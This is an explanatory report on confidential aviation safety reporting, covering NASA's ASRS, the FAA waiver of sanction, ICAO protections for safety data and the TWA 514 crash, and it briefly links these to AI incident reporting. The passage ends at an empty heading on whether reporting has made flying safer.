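# Confidential aviation safety reporting, the protection of safety data across borders, and what carries over to AI

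## What problem does confidential safety reporting solve?

In confidential safety reporting, people who work in a hazardous industry tell an outside body about mistakes and dangers, and that body promises not to reveal who they are. American civil aviation has had a national scheme since April 1976, when NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The system grew out of a single crash. Related international rules limit what courts, regulators and the press may do with cockpit recordings, witness statements and similar records. Both the American system and the international rules are based on the belief that people will describe their own errors only if nobody uses the description against them. Some schemes for reporting AI incidents copy these arrangements.

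### TWA Flight 514

On the morning of 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington. High crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National Airport, so the captain diverted to Dulles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates crashes, reconstructed what followed in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). When the aircraft was at 7,000 feet and 44 miles from Dulles, a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving an altitude limit. The captain took 1,800 feet to be the lowest permitted height, and the first officer started down at once. The aircraft hit the west slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, some 25 miles short of Dulles. All 92 people on board died.

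The approach chart was misleading because, as the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* explains, only its overhead view gave the 3,400-foot minimum for the stretch over the mountain. The side view showed nothing farther out than six miles from the runway, where it gave 1,800 feet. The captain noticed the 3,400 on the way down, but after talking it over with his crew he decided that the clearance overrode it, because he believed a controller watching him on radar would have set a limit if he needed one. The controller thought the flight was navigating for itself and was responsible for staying clear of the ground.

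Another crew had made the same mistake in October. Cleared for the same approach to Dulles, they descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out. They landed normally and noticed the error only when they reviewed the chart. They reported it because their airline had started a Flight Safety Awareness Program that January, which let pilots report without giving their names and promised not to punish them. The NTSB did not name the airline, but *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), in NASA's monthly bulletin CALLBACK, identifies it as United and dates the flight to six weeks before the crash.

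After receiving the report, United contacted the FAA at the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future clear flights for this approach at about 30 miles and watch them on radar when they had time. It tested the chart on several of its own pilots, who all read it correctly, and concluded that it need not recommend anything to the FAA. It also sent all its crews a notice warning that "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own, and that nobody should start down to the final altitude without checking the other minimums. TWA's crews never received the notice. According to *Secret is safe*, in the magazine of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA said it did not know what to do with United's information. The NTSB's account is closer to the events and less damning. According to the NTSB, one tower heard about the matter informally, and nobody there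 or at United was responsible for telling other airlines.

Nobody can show that the notice would have changed the TWA captain's mind, since he had the correct minimum altitude in front of him and decided it didn't apply, but it did address the point he got wrong. The FAA already knew about the general confusion. TWA had written to it in July 1970 that pilots and controllers disagreed about what an approach clearance permitted and that the result could be disastrous. The FAA sent controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it the following June, and the NTSB listed the agency's failure to resolve the problem in time among the contributing factors. United's report could have added evidence that the confusion had actually misled a trained crew, and where it had happened.

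### Accidents, incidents and near misses

*Annex 13* (2024), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, supplies the definitions that investigators use. An accident is an event in the operation of an aircraft, between the time the first person boards to fly and the time the last one gets off, in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. An injury is serious if, for instance, it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, beginning within a week of the injury. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safety. A serious incident is one whose circumstances show a high probability of an accident, and ICAO adds in a note that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result".

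"Near miss" is the everyday term for an event that caused no harm but could easily have done so, such as United's October flight. By ICAO's logic, that flight belongs with TWA 514, because both crews made the same error in the same place, and the outcomes differed for reasons that had little to do with how well either crew understood the chart.

A crash leaves wreckage, recordings and a public inquiry. The October flight ended with the aircraft parked at its gate and a few people aware of what had happened. Even when a machine records the flight path, it does not record why the captain believed that 1,800 feet was safe. ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, from the office that runs the NASA system, mainly argues that the way to learn why people did what they did is to ask them. The argument has grown stronger as aircraft have improved. William Reynard, who directed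 the system from 1980 to 1996, observed in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that better equipment had made human error stand out as a cause of accidents.

The receiver of a confidential report can learn who sent it and promises not to tell, while an anonymous report carries no identity at all. Anonymous reporting does not require the sender to trust the receiver, and a frightened person may be unwilling to report any other way, but the receiver cannot ask the sender to clarify the account. NASA's analysts telephone reporters when an account is unclear, and their bulletin, *Callback*, is named after this practice, according to the magazine Flying. After receiving a confidential report, the NASA system removes whatever identifies the sender, so that only an anonymous text remains.

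### Why people keep quiet

At the NTSB's hearing on TWA 514, witnesses testified that reports of unsafe conditions did not reach the FAA or the airlines because people were afraid of punishment. The FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe flight procedures around airports, and the witnesses asked for one that gave immunity to people who used it. The testimony doesn't show how many reports were withheld, since nobody can count the reports that people decided not to write, but their motives for withholding them are fairly easy to trace.

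A pilot who reports a mistake has reasons to worry. The FAA can suspend the certificate they need to work, their employer may not want to keep someone with a violation on file, and legal action may follow. *Protection of Information from Safety Data Collection Systems*, a paper by Espinola, Costa and Maurino on ICAO's work, described a trend in which authorities used safety information for discipline and enforcement and courts admitted it as evidence, in some cases leading to criminal charges over inadvertent errors. Controllers in the United States are in an even more awkward position because the FAA is both their regulator and their employer. Airlines also have reasons not to share safety information. The ASRS office lists fear of liability, the wish not to look bad and the risk of giving competitors an advantage. The office has an interest in making this point because it runs the alternative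 to company schemes, but the United case supports it in a milder form, since even an airline that acted in good faith saw no need to tell its rivals.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a captain descends too early in cloud, finds the mistake after landing, and believes that nobody else noticed. A suspension would cost him $30,000 in pay, and the FAA has a 2 per cent chance of finding out by itself. If he stays silent, he loses an average of 0.02 × $30,000 = $600. If he reports the mistake to the FAA under his own name, the chance of a suspension rises to 40 per cent, and he loses an average of 0.40 × $30,000 = $12,000, which is $11,400 more than if he stays silent.

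Suppose his report would cut the chance of a fatal crash on that approach by one in ten thousand. If the aircraft carries 92 people and preventing each death is worth $10 million, the report is worth $92,000 to the public, about eight times what it costs him. He bears all of the cost and receives almost none of the benefit, so a captain who considers only his own interest will not report.

If he can instead report to a body that never passes on his name, his expected cost falls back to $600, the same as for silence. On these figures, confidentiality removes the deterrent to reporting but gives him no reason to fill in the form. The FAA therefore adds a waiver of sanction, a promise not to penalize a qualifying reporter. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, he must file within ten days, and the waiver can apply even when the FAA learns of the event from another source. The waiver removes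 the $600 expected cost and makes reporting the safer choice, although the finding that he broke a rule stays on his record. This calculation leaves out conscience, which leads some people to report whatever the penalty, and embarrassment, which keeps others from reporting even when there is none.

The protection needs limits, so the NASA system excludes crimes, deliberate unsafe acts and accidents. When the FAA announced a reporting programme in May 1975, it invited people to send reports directly to the agency. It soon recognised that few would confide in the body that could punish them, so it asked NASA to run the programme as an intermediary.

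### ICAO and its rules

TWA 514 was a domestic flight, so American agencies could act on its lessons without other countries' help. An airline that flies abroad uses other countries' charts and controllers, and if one of its planes crashes there, foreign investigators hold the recordings. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty under which ICAO works, governs such cases. ICAO's Council adopts detailed rules on each subject and publishes them as Annexes to the Convention. Annex 13, which dates from 1951, covers accident and incident investigations and makes prevention, not blame, their sole objective. In 2013, Annex 19 took over the general provisions on safety management, along with the protection of safety data and the people who supply it.

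An Annex contains Standards, which use the verb "shall", and Recommended Practices, which use "should". ICAO considers uniform application of a Standard "necessary" for safety or regularity, and of a Recommended Practice "desirable". States "will conform" to Standards and "will endeavour to conform" to Recommended Practices.

Under Article 38 of the Convention, a state can depart from a Standard without breaching the treaty if it notifies ICAO of how its national rules or practices differ. For a Recommended Practice, ICAO only invites states to give notice where the difference matters for safety. For example, a country whose constitution lets judges demand any evidence cannot promise to keep cockpit recordings from the courts. It therefore files a difference, so other governments know what may happen to a recording made on its territory. But filing a difference does not release a state from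 duties in the Convention itself, and when the Council adopted Annex 13 it noted that some duties come from Article 26. For accidents covered by that article, the state where the crash happened must open an inquiry, let the state of registry appoint observers, and send that state the findings.

States can register disapproval of an amendment to Annex 13 before it takes effect, as a letter from ICAO (2024) illustrates for another Annex. The ICAO Council adopted the latest amendment in the current edition of Annex 13 on 18 March 2024. It took effect on 22 July, and most of it became applicable on 28 November. The next amendment becomes applicable in November 2028. The Council of the EU (2026) decided that the Union would support it and laid down how member states should agree on any remaining difference.

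ICAO Annexes set rules for governments, so a pilot who wants to know whether a prosecutor can read his report has to look at the law of the country concerned. When Espinola and colleagues surveyed the field, before Annex 19 existed, few states had passed laws to protect reports or electronically gathered flight data. Both had weaker protection than accident records, for which ICAO's wording dealt explicitly with use in court. The notes of trained observers who ride in cockpits to watch normal flights had no ICAO protection of their own. The table lists the three main kinds of safety information and the ICAO rule that covers each.

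| Kind of information | Examples | Main ICAO rule | What the rule provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | A pilot's account of an altitude error | Annex 19 (earlier, Annex 13, chapter 8) | Reporting brings no punishment, and the source stays protected |
| Routinely recorded data | Flight data that an airline collects and analyses | Annex 19, with Annex 6 on aircraft operation | Airlines analyse the data without punishing crews, and safeguard the source |
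| Accident investigation records | Witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, medical information, investigators' opinions | Annex 13, paragraph 5.12, with Appendix 2 since 2016 | No use outside the investigation, unless a competent authority, often a court, finds that the benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations |

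## How does NASA's reporting system handle a report?

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, used to fly himself around California. On one flight he clipped the corner of Class B airspace, the zone around a very busy airport that a pilot may enter only with a controller's explicit permission. The controller had told him to "remain clear", but another radio call blocked part of the message, and he believed he had been cleared to enter. The incursion had no consequences. Accascina tells the story in *Safe for Whom?*, a 2026 CircleID essay on reporting AI incidents. He explains that he reported it to ASRS because NASA could not punish him and had no interest in finding someone to blame.

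### The identity strip

A pilot can file online or by post. The top of the form is a strip with the sender's name, address and telephone numbers, which NASA stamps with the date and time and sends back. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular now in force, NASA keeps no copy of the strip unless the report describes an accident or a crime.

While NASA holds the strip, its analysts can telephone the sender. Once NASA returns it, the strip is his proof that he filed in time, which he needs if the FAA finds out about the event and he wants the waiver of sanction. He can show the FAA that he reported without showing what he wrote. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so it cannot replace a lost one.

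In the first version of the system, from 1976 to 1979, the FAA had 45 days after an incident to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it. If someone had, the FAA normally dropped disciplinary action against everybody involved. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites a set of about 3,300 such queries from 1978, of which 175 matched a report. NASA did not reveal names, but it was answering questions from the FAA's enforcement side about particular events. The 1979 rules required pilots to prove that they had filed a report, so the FAA no longer needed to ask.

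### Reading and calling back

Two analysts read every report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which covers the system up to December 2023. They look first for urgent hazards and then decide which reports need full analysis. Most reports are not analysed further, though NASA records their broad category. Only about 7 per cent reach the public database, according to AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with Linda Connell, who directed the system until early 2018. If several people report the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. If the controller had also reported the misunderstanding on Accascina's flight, the record would have included both accounts.

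An analyst who called Accascina could have asked whether he repeated the clearance to the controller, since repeating it would have given the controller a chance to correct him. In 1979, analysts needed to call the senders of about 16 per cent of reports and reached about 70 per cent of them, so they spoke to roughly one reporter in nine.

The analysts may not call anyone else to confirm or refute a report. Reynard explains that the system's mandate forbids it and that they lack the resources to investigate anyway. A call to the control room about a blocked clearance on a particular afternoon could also reveal to the people there who had complained. As a result, NASA publishes claims it has not checked. The FAA warns users of the database that flight recorders show even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, and that some reporters may play down their part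 in a violation.

### Taking the names out

To de-identify a report, the analysts replace the names of people and companies and the aircraft's registration with substitutes. The most common substitute is "Airport ZZZ", which stands in for an airport's name.

As an invented example, suppose a pilot reported that he was flying a Cessna past San Francisco when a controller's call broke up, and he included the plane's registration and the controller's name. The public version might still mention a Cessna but replace San Francisco with "ZZZ" and leave out the registration and the name. Readers would still learn which words were lost, what the pilot assumed and why that seemed reasonable to him. In NASA's parallel scheme for railway workers, analysts also remove dates and times that could identify a person, or make them less precise.

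The details that identify a pilot are often the ones that locate the hazard. If United's crew had sent their October 1974 report to such a system, and an analyst had changed Dulles to ZZZ, readers would have learned that pilots could misunderstand an approach clearance, but not which chart to look at. Aviation organisations asked NASA to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database before they would back the system. NASA went on removing make and model until 1995, so a researcher could not use those records to find a fault specific to one aircraft type.

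NASA partly gets around this by sending alert messages to whoever can fix the hazard. An alert can name the place without naming the person. In 2023, for example, NASA sent one about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles. The airport replied that it would enlarge the painted X on a closed stretch of pavement and move it nearer the runway, so that nobody would mistake the pavement for a usable taxiway.

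### Alerts, the database and CALLBACK

NASA issues Alert Bulletins for time-critical hazards and For Your Information notices for less urgent ones, and it discusses some of these hazards with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. In the early years, NASA issued a bulletin only if the report was credible, something other than negligence created a risk of an accident, and the analysts thought a remedy was technically feasible. A report of a single blocked radio call would probably have failed the last requirement. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, and it does not issue its own safety recommendations.

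Reports chosen for full analysis receive standard codes, so a researcher can search for every misheard clearance, for example. After a final check, the record enters the public database and NASA destroys the paper and electronic originals. From then on, NASA cannot connect the text with its author, and even a litigant with a subpoena could not obtain the author's name from it.

CALLBACK, a free monthly bulletin published since 1979, also prints excerpts from some reports. Accascina values this because the individual report stays secret while pilots outside the airlines can read the lesson. A minor event may matter only when others like it are reported. Reynard admits that his staff once thought many reports trivial, until a series of them pointed to a common cause, and that they gave up trying to define a trivial report.

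Reynard's office also returned the strip to each reporter straight away, along with two blank forms, a letter of thanks and the current issue of CALLBACK. He encouraged analysts to add a short personal note. He believed most people would stop reporting if they saw no result.

### What NASA must pass on

NASA must forward two kinds of report with the sender's name still attached. Reports of crimes, such as hijacking, smuggling and sabotage, go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the NTSB and the FAA. The form carries a printed warning, reproduced in NASA (2021), not to use it for either purpose. If someone does, the staff tell him that they had to forward his report and that he has lost his protection.

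NASA does not screen reports for breaches of the FAA's flying rules. A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule loses the waiver of penalties, but NASA does not report him to the authorities unless he has committed a crime or had an accident.

The exclusion of accidents is harder to defend if the aim is to learn from reports. If Accascina had hit another aircraft after the same misunderstanding, his account would have been more valuable, but NASA would not have promised to keep it secret. Reynard justifies the exclusion on legal grounds, arguing that NASA's staff cannot put themselves above the law by withholding evidence of an accident or a crime. In addition, the NTSB already investigates accidents.

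For all other reports, the FAA has promised not to ask NASA for any report or other information that might identify anyone involved in the event, and NASA has promised not to release it. This protects the controller in Accascina's story as well as Accascina. The promises are in a circular that does not have the force of law, but since 1979 a legally binding regulation has barred the FAA from using the reports, or information derived from them, to punish anybody, again except for crimes and accidents. The FAA can still act on what it learns elsewhere, for instance from a controller's own observation.

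### Why the FAA gave up the reports

The programme that the FAA ran itself in 1975 already offered a waiver of disciplinary action. Connell recalls that it had received no reports after six months, while Eisenbraun describes a light flow. The FAA signed its first agreement with NASA on 15 August, less than four months after the programme's launch.

Besides the general fear of a regulator, pilots had a particular grievance against the FAA. In the 1960s and early 1970s the agency had asked the aviation community to help with a study of near collisions. Participants came to believe that the FAA had not shared the data with them and had manipulated or omitted some of it. Most aviation organisations opposed the new programme when it arrived. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself, and proposed NASA instead.

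NASA was a convenient choice because scientists at its Ames Research Center in California were already studying human error in flying and had started work on an anonymous reporting scheme modelled on a military one. NASA also wanted the data for its own research. The FAA then asked the organisations of pilots, controllers and business operators for their support. These groups agreed to recommend the system to their members after they won the changes to the database.

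NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 in the first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the project. The FAA had offered a waiver both before and after NASA took over receiving reports, so the waiver alone cannot explain the difference in reporting. The switch to NASA probably explains much of it, but its direct effect is hard to isolate because unions and associations were now urging their members to report, and their support was a result of bringing in NASA.

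### What makes an intermediary trusted

A trusted intermediary receives reports and stands between the reporter and the authority that can punish, but has no power to punish anyone itself. This matters because an enforcement agency can withdraw a promise of leniency. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver of penalties for reporters. His plan would have left NASA's confidentiality intact, so the names of past reporters would have been as safe as before. If the FAA had held the reports, pilots would have had to trust Bond to keep them confidential too.

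The intermediary should also have no commercial stake, because a company with one might not share the lessons of its reports with others, as happened with United's notice in 1974. Such a company can still get reports, since many airlines run their own schemes under agreements with the FAA and the pilots' unions, and pilots use them. Airlines can now send copies of their internal reports to NASA, which has no reason to protect one carrier's reputation against another's.

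Analysts need technical knowledge to recognise hazards that the reporter may have missed and to know which details would identify the reporter. NASA (2021) describes de-identification as case-by-case work that needs operational experience, and says its expert analysts have spent at least ten years in flying, air traffic control, dispatch or maintenance. In 2018, however, the first readers of reports included student pilots from San Jose State University, who worked beside retired professionals.

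A new intermediary cannot have a record of keeping secrets, so in 1976 NASA relied on a written agreement, the endorsement of the organisations and an advisory committee that included users of the system. It has since built up that record. The FAA's 2021 circular states that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. Both agencies have an interest in that claim, and outsiders cannot audit files that no longer exist. But if the FAA punished a pilot based on his own report, he would know where the information had come from and would have every reason to complain.

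### Who pays

The FAA reimburses NASA for the work on the reports, which looks like a serious weakness in this arrangement. But NASA itself pays for the director, which NASA (2016) presents as a way of assuring independence and confidentiality. The people who open the reports work for neither agency. In 2018 they were 28 employees, some part-time, of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton.

Because the FAA funds the system, it could try to get reporters' names, but its agreement with NASA forbids this, and NASA has usually returned them already. It could also press NASA to keep quiet about failings at the FAA, which runs air traffic control. Of the 1,556 alerts that NASA lists by subject for 2014 to 2023, 296 (19 per cent) concerned air traffic control procedures, operations or equipment. This suggests that NASA doesn't routinely hold back such alerts, although nobody can count the ones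 it decided not to send.

The FAA does have influence over the programme through the programme's budget. Connell said that funding had been flat since 1997, while the number of reports set a new record almost every year. Analysts choose reports for the public database by their safety value, and she did not blame the budget for the small share that get in, but an office with more staff could analyse more reports. In June 2025, when NASA asked the public for comments on the programme, some pilots feared cuts. The pilots' association, AOPA, replied in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that it had been told the request was part of a routine review.

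### The British version

The United Kingdom has had a comparable scheme, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), since 1982. A charity runs it, and a board of trustees has governed it in its present form since 1996. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, funds the aviation side with a grant, and shipping bodies fund the maritime side. The whole charity's income was £587,238 in the year to March 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *The CHIRP Charitable Trust*.

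CHIRP refuses anonymous reports because its staff want to be able to ask the reporter questions and tell him what happened. They do more with the answers than NASA does. According to CHIRP's *What we do*, they go over the report with the reporter and, if he consents, raise the concern with the organisation responsible without naming him. They then tell him what the organisation did and, if he agrees, publish the report with the organisation's reply. In a case like Accascina's, CHIRP could ask the control centre how it handles blocked transmissions and send him the answer. NASA would have little chance of doing so once it had returned his strip, and it could hardly do so for everyone when it received about 8,800 reports a month in 2023.

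This service makes it harder to keep the reporter's identity secret. CHIRP keeps his name and details on file until it closes the case. An employer who receives a specific complaint may also guess who made it, even with the name removed, which is a good reason to ask for the reporter's consent before passing it on.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP)* (2024), a circular describing the scheme to British aviators, offers no waiver of penalties. It recommends CHIRP to people who want to protect their identity and to those who have already complained to their company or the regulator without result. Such people may care more about getting a hazard fixed than about avoiding a penalty. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without a waiver, but not without a ban on using reports against the people who sent them.

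British reporters rely on a charity, CHIRP, and American reporters on a government research agency, NASA. In each country, the regulator that reporters are avoiding funds the programme. If the CAA stopped its grant, CHIRP could lose its aviation programme, but the CAA would not get the reporters' names.

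## What protection does a person who reports to NASA get?

A pilot who sends NASA a report gets two protections from the FAA, and he can lose one while keeping the other. Section 91.25 of the FAA's regulations bars the agency from using the report for enforcement. The waiver of sanction protects him from some of the consequences of the conduct he reported.

### The ban on using reports

Section 91.25 covers both a report and information derived from it, so an inspector who saw a report could not use it as a lead to collect evidence elsewhere. The ban excludes accidents and crimes but has no conditions about conduct or timing, so it protects even a pilot who broke a rule on purpose or filed a month late.

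The regulation is in Part 91, the FAA's general operating rules. In its 2021 circular, the FAA describes the regulation as covering enforcement under that part. The agency also promises not to use reports in any enforcement action. A mechanic whose mistake falls under a different part may therefore depend on that promise, which does not have the force of law.

### The four conditions of the waiver

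The FAA treats filing a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude", and it imposes no fine and no suspension on a reporter who meets these conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It involved no crime, no accident and no action under 49 U.S.C. 44709, the statute on re-examining certificate holders, that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found him in violation of aviation law or its regulations in any enforcement action during the five years before the event.
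4. He proves that he sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he became aware of it or should have.

The promise mentions fines and suspensions, but not revocation, which takes the certificate away altogether.

Pilots and the FAA have fought mostly over the word "inadvertent". The NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, has held that a mistake can be neither deliberate nor inadvertent. The law firm Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction Not as Easy* describes one such case.

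The leading court ruling is *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982, reproduced by Justia). A Western Airlines captain landed by mistake at Buffalo, Wyoming, instead of Sheridan, and lost his case. The judges reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee acts inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup on the edge of a table does not, because he chose where to put it, even if he didn't want it to spill. By the same reasoning, a pilot who chooses not to check his position has not acted inadvertently when he lands in the wrong place.

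The D.C. Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, was similarly strict with a flight instructor whose aircraft twice entered the restricted airspace around the capital. He had experience flying there, and both times his transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar, worked after someone told him to switch it to the right channel. The court accepted the NTSB's finding that he had not acted inadvertently.

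Richard Boeta did better. He flew a jet in airspace where aircraft cruise with reduced vertical spacing, although no operator had authorization to fly that aircraft there, and the FAA suspended his certificate for 60 days. The NTSB refused him the waiver because it found that he had chosen not to check. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit reversed that refusal and vacated the suspension in *Richard L. Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The dissenting judge, in the opinion published in Cetient's *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, thought that Boeta had chosen not to check because he had good reason to doubt the authorization. Since judges on the same panel disagreed about this, a pilot can hardly predict how his own case will go. But the ruling showed that a pilot can enforce the waiver in court, even though the circular is not law.

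The finding of a violation stays on the pilot's record and disqualifies him from another waiver for five years. Dyer, in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, tells pilots that they can use the immunity only once every five years. That is the practical effect, though the FAA sets no such quota and anyone may file as many reports as he likes.

Many pilots never need this protection, because the FAA can also respond to a violation with compliance action, such as extra training, which involves no finding of violation. An FAA official quoted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* said that this policy extends the earlier voluntary programmes' protection from punishment to the whole industry.

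Until 2011 the ten days ran from the violation. *Time to file a NASA report*, by Martin, a lawyer who advises AOPA members, describes the usual problem. A pilot briefly enters airspace without permission and doesn't notice, and an inspector telephones several weeks later, when it is too late to file. Many officials gave such pilots the waiver anyway, and in December 2011 the FAA wrote that practice into the circular. Shackelford hoped the change would also help when a mechanic's error came to light long after the work. NASA's short list of the conditions still counts ten days from the event, so it is safer for a pilot to assume that deadline.

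Air traffic controllers do not get this waiver. They have a separate FAA programme with its own terms.

### An invented case

Suppose that on 1 June 2026 a private pilot, Marta, mishears a clearance and climbs to 5,500 feet when the controller has cleared her only to 5,000. The controller radios her to phone him, and he reports the deviation to the FAA. On 6 June she files a report with NASA and admits that she was tired and didn't repeat the clearance. She has no earlier violations.

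The FAA investigates based on the controller's account, finds that Marta broke a rule and proposes a 30-day suspension. Marta shows the strip that NASA stamped and returned to her, and the FAA drops the suspension, but the finding goes on her record. The FAA does not learn about the tiredness unless she or someone else mentions it. The table changes one fact at a time in this example.

| Changed fact | Waiver of sanction | Ban on using her report |
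|---|---|---|
| She heard "5,000" and climbed anyway to get above cloud | Lost, because she acted deliberately | Holds |
| The FAA found her in violation in 2023 | Lost until five years have passed | Holds |
| She files on 12 June | Lost by one day | Holds |
| Only her co-pilot files | Lost, because she cannot prove that she reported | Holds |
| The inquiry leads to FAA action that shows she doesn't understand clearances | Lost, because her competence is in question | Holds |
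| Her sudden descent breaks a passenger's leg | Lost, because a serious injury makes the event an accident | Lost |
| She was smuggling drugs | Lost | Lost |

In the last two rows, NASA would also forward the report with Marta's name on it, including the part about being tired, and she would have been better off not sending it.

Changing some of the facts would make the outcome less certain. If an altitude alert had sounded and Marta had delayed checking it, the FAA could cite *Ferguson* to argue that she made a choice. If nobody had spoken to her by radio and she first heard of the deviation in a letter on 1 July, she would have until 11 July to file, though the FAA could argue that a careful pilot would have noticed the wrong altitude during the flight.

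### What kind of immunity this is

Pilots often call this protection "immunity", a word that can mean several things. A waiver of sanction, which Marta received, cancels the penalty but leaves the finding of guilt in place. Use immunity stops an authority from using a person's statement against him, although it can still punish him on other evidence. Section 91.25 gives reporters strong use immunity against the FAA because it also covers information derived from their reports.

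NASA's system does not grant transactional immunity, which is full immunity from prosecution and protects a person from punishment for an event regardless of the evidence. Reynard applies the term to the waiver, but that is a generous description, because the FAA can still put a violation on the pilot's record and the waiver has no effect on criminal charges.

Neither section 91.25 nor the circular creates an evidentiary privilege, which would let someone refuse to produce a document in court. Reports are safe from litigants chiefly because NASA destroys whatever would link them to the people who filed them. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes a scheme for veterans' health care that was modelled on NASA's. Congress has protected that scheme's reports by statute from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents.

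Under a separate rule, *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), the FAA does not disclose certain safety and security information that people volunteer to the agency itself. This does not give them immunity, because the FAA already has the information.

### The dispute of 1979

Under the original waiver, one report protected everyone involved in an event. FAA administrator Langhorne Bond called the waiver "blanket immunity" and tried to abolish it, announcing his plan in March 1979.

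Bond argued that the waiver weakened accountability. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but could not pursue another 116, roughly a quarter of the total, because of the waiver. He said at least one airline handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. A pilot who filed could escape any penalty, even for breaking a rule in front of witnesses. Bond also thought he had little to lose, because his regional directors told him the reports contained nothing significant that the FAA did not already know.

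His opponents admitted that some pilots abused the waiver, but they disputed how much it had hindered enforcement. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, calculated that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not query NASA within its 45-day limit. He traced another 40 per cent to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. If those shares apply to the 116 airline cases, the waiver alone had stopped fewer than 40 in two years. John Winant, who chaired the system's advisory subcommittee, pointed out that the waiver did not apply in 21 of the 175 cases in which a report had matched an FAA query. FAA staff had apparently dropped those 21 because they didn't know the rules.

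The opponents' main fear was that people would stop reporting. The FAA had run a reporting scheme for near collisions from 1968 to 1971 and revoked the immunity it gave reporters after about a year. Reports fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the scheme. This supports the opponents' fear less than it seems to, because those reports went to the FAA rather than to NASA.

But pilots didn't necessarily see the difference. John O'Donnell, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said that nobody would describe an incident in detail and then let the FAA build a case against him. He had misread the plan, since the FAA would never have seen the description. If the head of the main pilots' union could misread it, so could his members, and they would have stopped reporting.

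After a House hearing on 3 April, Bond compromised with the advisory subcommittee. The FAA published the new terms in June, and they took effect on 1 July 1979. The waiver now protected only people who had filed reports themselves, and the FAA continued investigations until it made a finding. Reporters had ten days to file instead of five. A pilot with any violation since the programme began in 1975 could not use the waiver. By 1985, the FAA had shortened that period to the current five years. In exchange, reporters got the regulation that is now section 91.25.

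Reporting continued after the change and eventually grew. NASA had been receiving a little over 5,000 reports a year before the change. NASA (1996) counted 2,568 in March 1996 alone, and AOPA gives about 100,000 a year for 2025. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes a rise from about 3,000 a year to 32,000. Because 3,000 is lower than the figure from before the change, reporting may have dipped in the early 1980s. Monthly counts from before and after July 1979 could confirm or rule this out.

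The growth doesn't prove Bond right, because he never got to abolish the waiver, and it doesn't show that the waiver was vital either. Reynard points out that pilots and controllers had not specifically asked for the waiver in 1975 and 1976. He also thought the 1979 compromise probably saved the programme, because the FAA would eventually have ended a waiver as broad as the original.

Controllers, however, reported much less than before. They had sent 44.5 per cent of roughly the first 14,000 reports, or about 2,000 a year. In March 1996 they sent 83, about 3 per cent of that month's total, or roughly 1,000 a year. John Leyden, president of their union, had told Congress in 1979 that controllers would hesitate to report if doing so could implicate pilots or fellow controllers, and the new waiver no longer covered anyone but the reporter. The decline fits his prediction, but one month is a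 small sample, and the FAA's dismissal of most of the country's controllers after their 1981 strike may also have contributed.

### Whom the waiver does not bind

The waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so an airline can still discipline or dismiss a captain for an event even if the FAA has waived his suspension. The airline will not get his report from NASA, but it may already have it if he filed through the company. In airline-run programmes, a committee of representatives from the airline, the FAA and the union reviews each report, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

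Prosecutors made no promise either, and they can bring charges on whatever evidence they find. Private plaintiffs can sue. Suppose Marta's passenger was only bruised, so the event was not an accident and NASA kept Marta's name secret. The passenger could still claim damages, and if a court ordered Marta to produce her own copy of the report, she would have no privilege to cite.

A foreign regulator is equally free to act. If Marta had made her mistake in Canadian airspace, the Canadian authorities could have penalized her under their own rules despite her stamped strip from NASA.

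## Has confidential reporting made flying safer?

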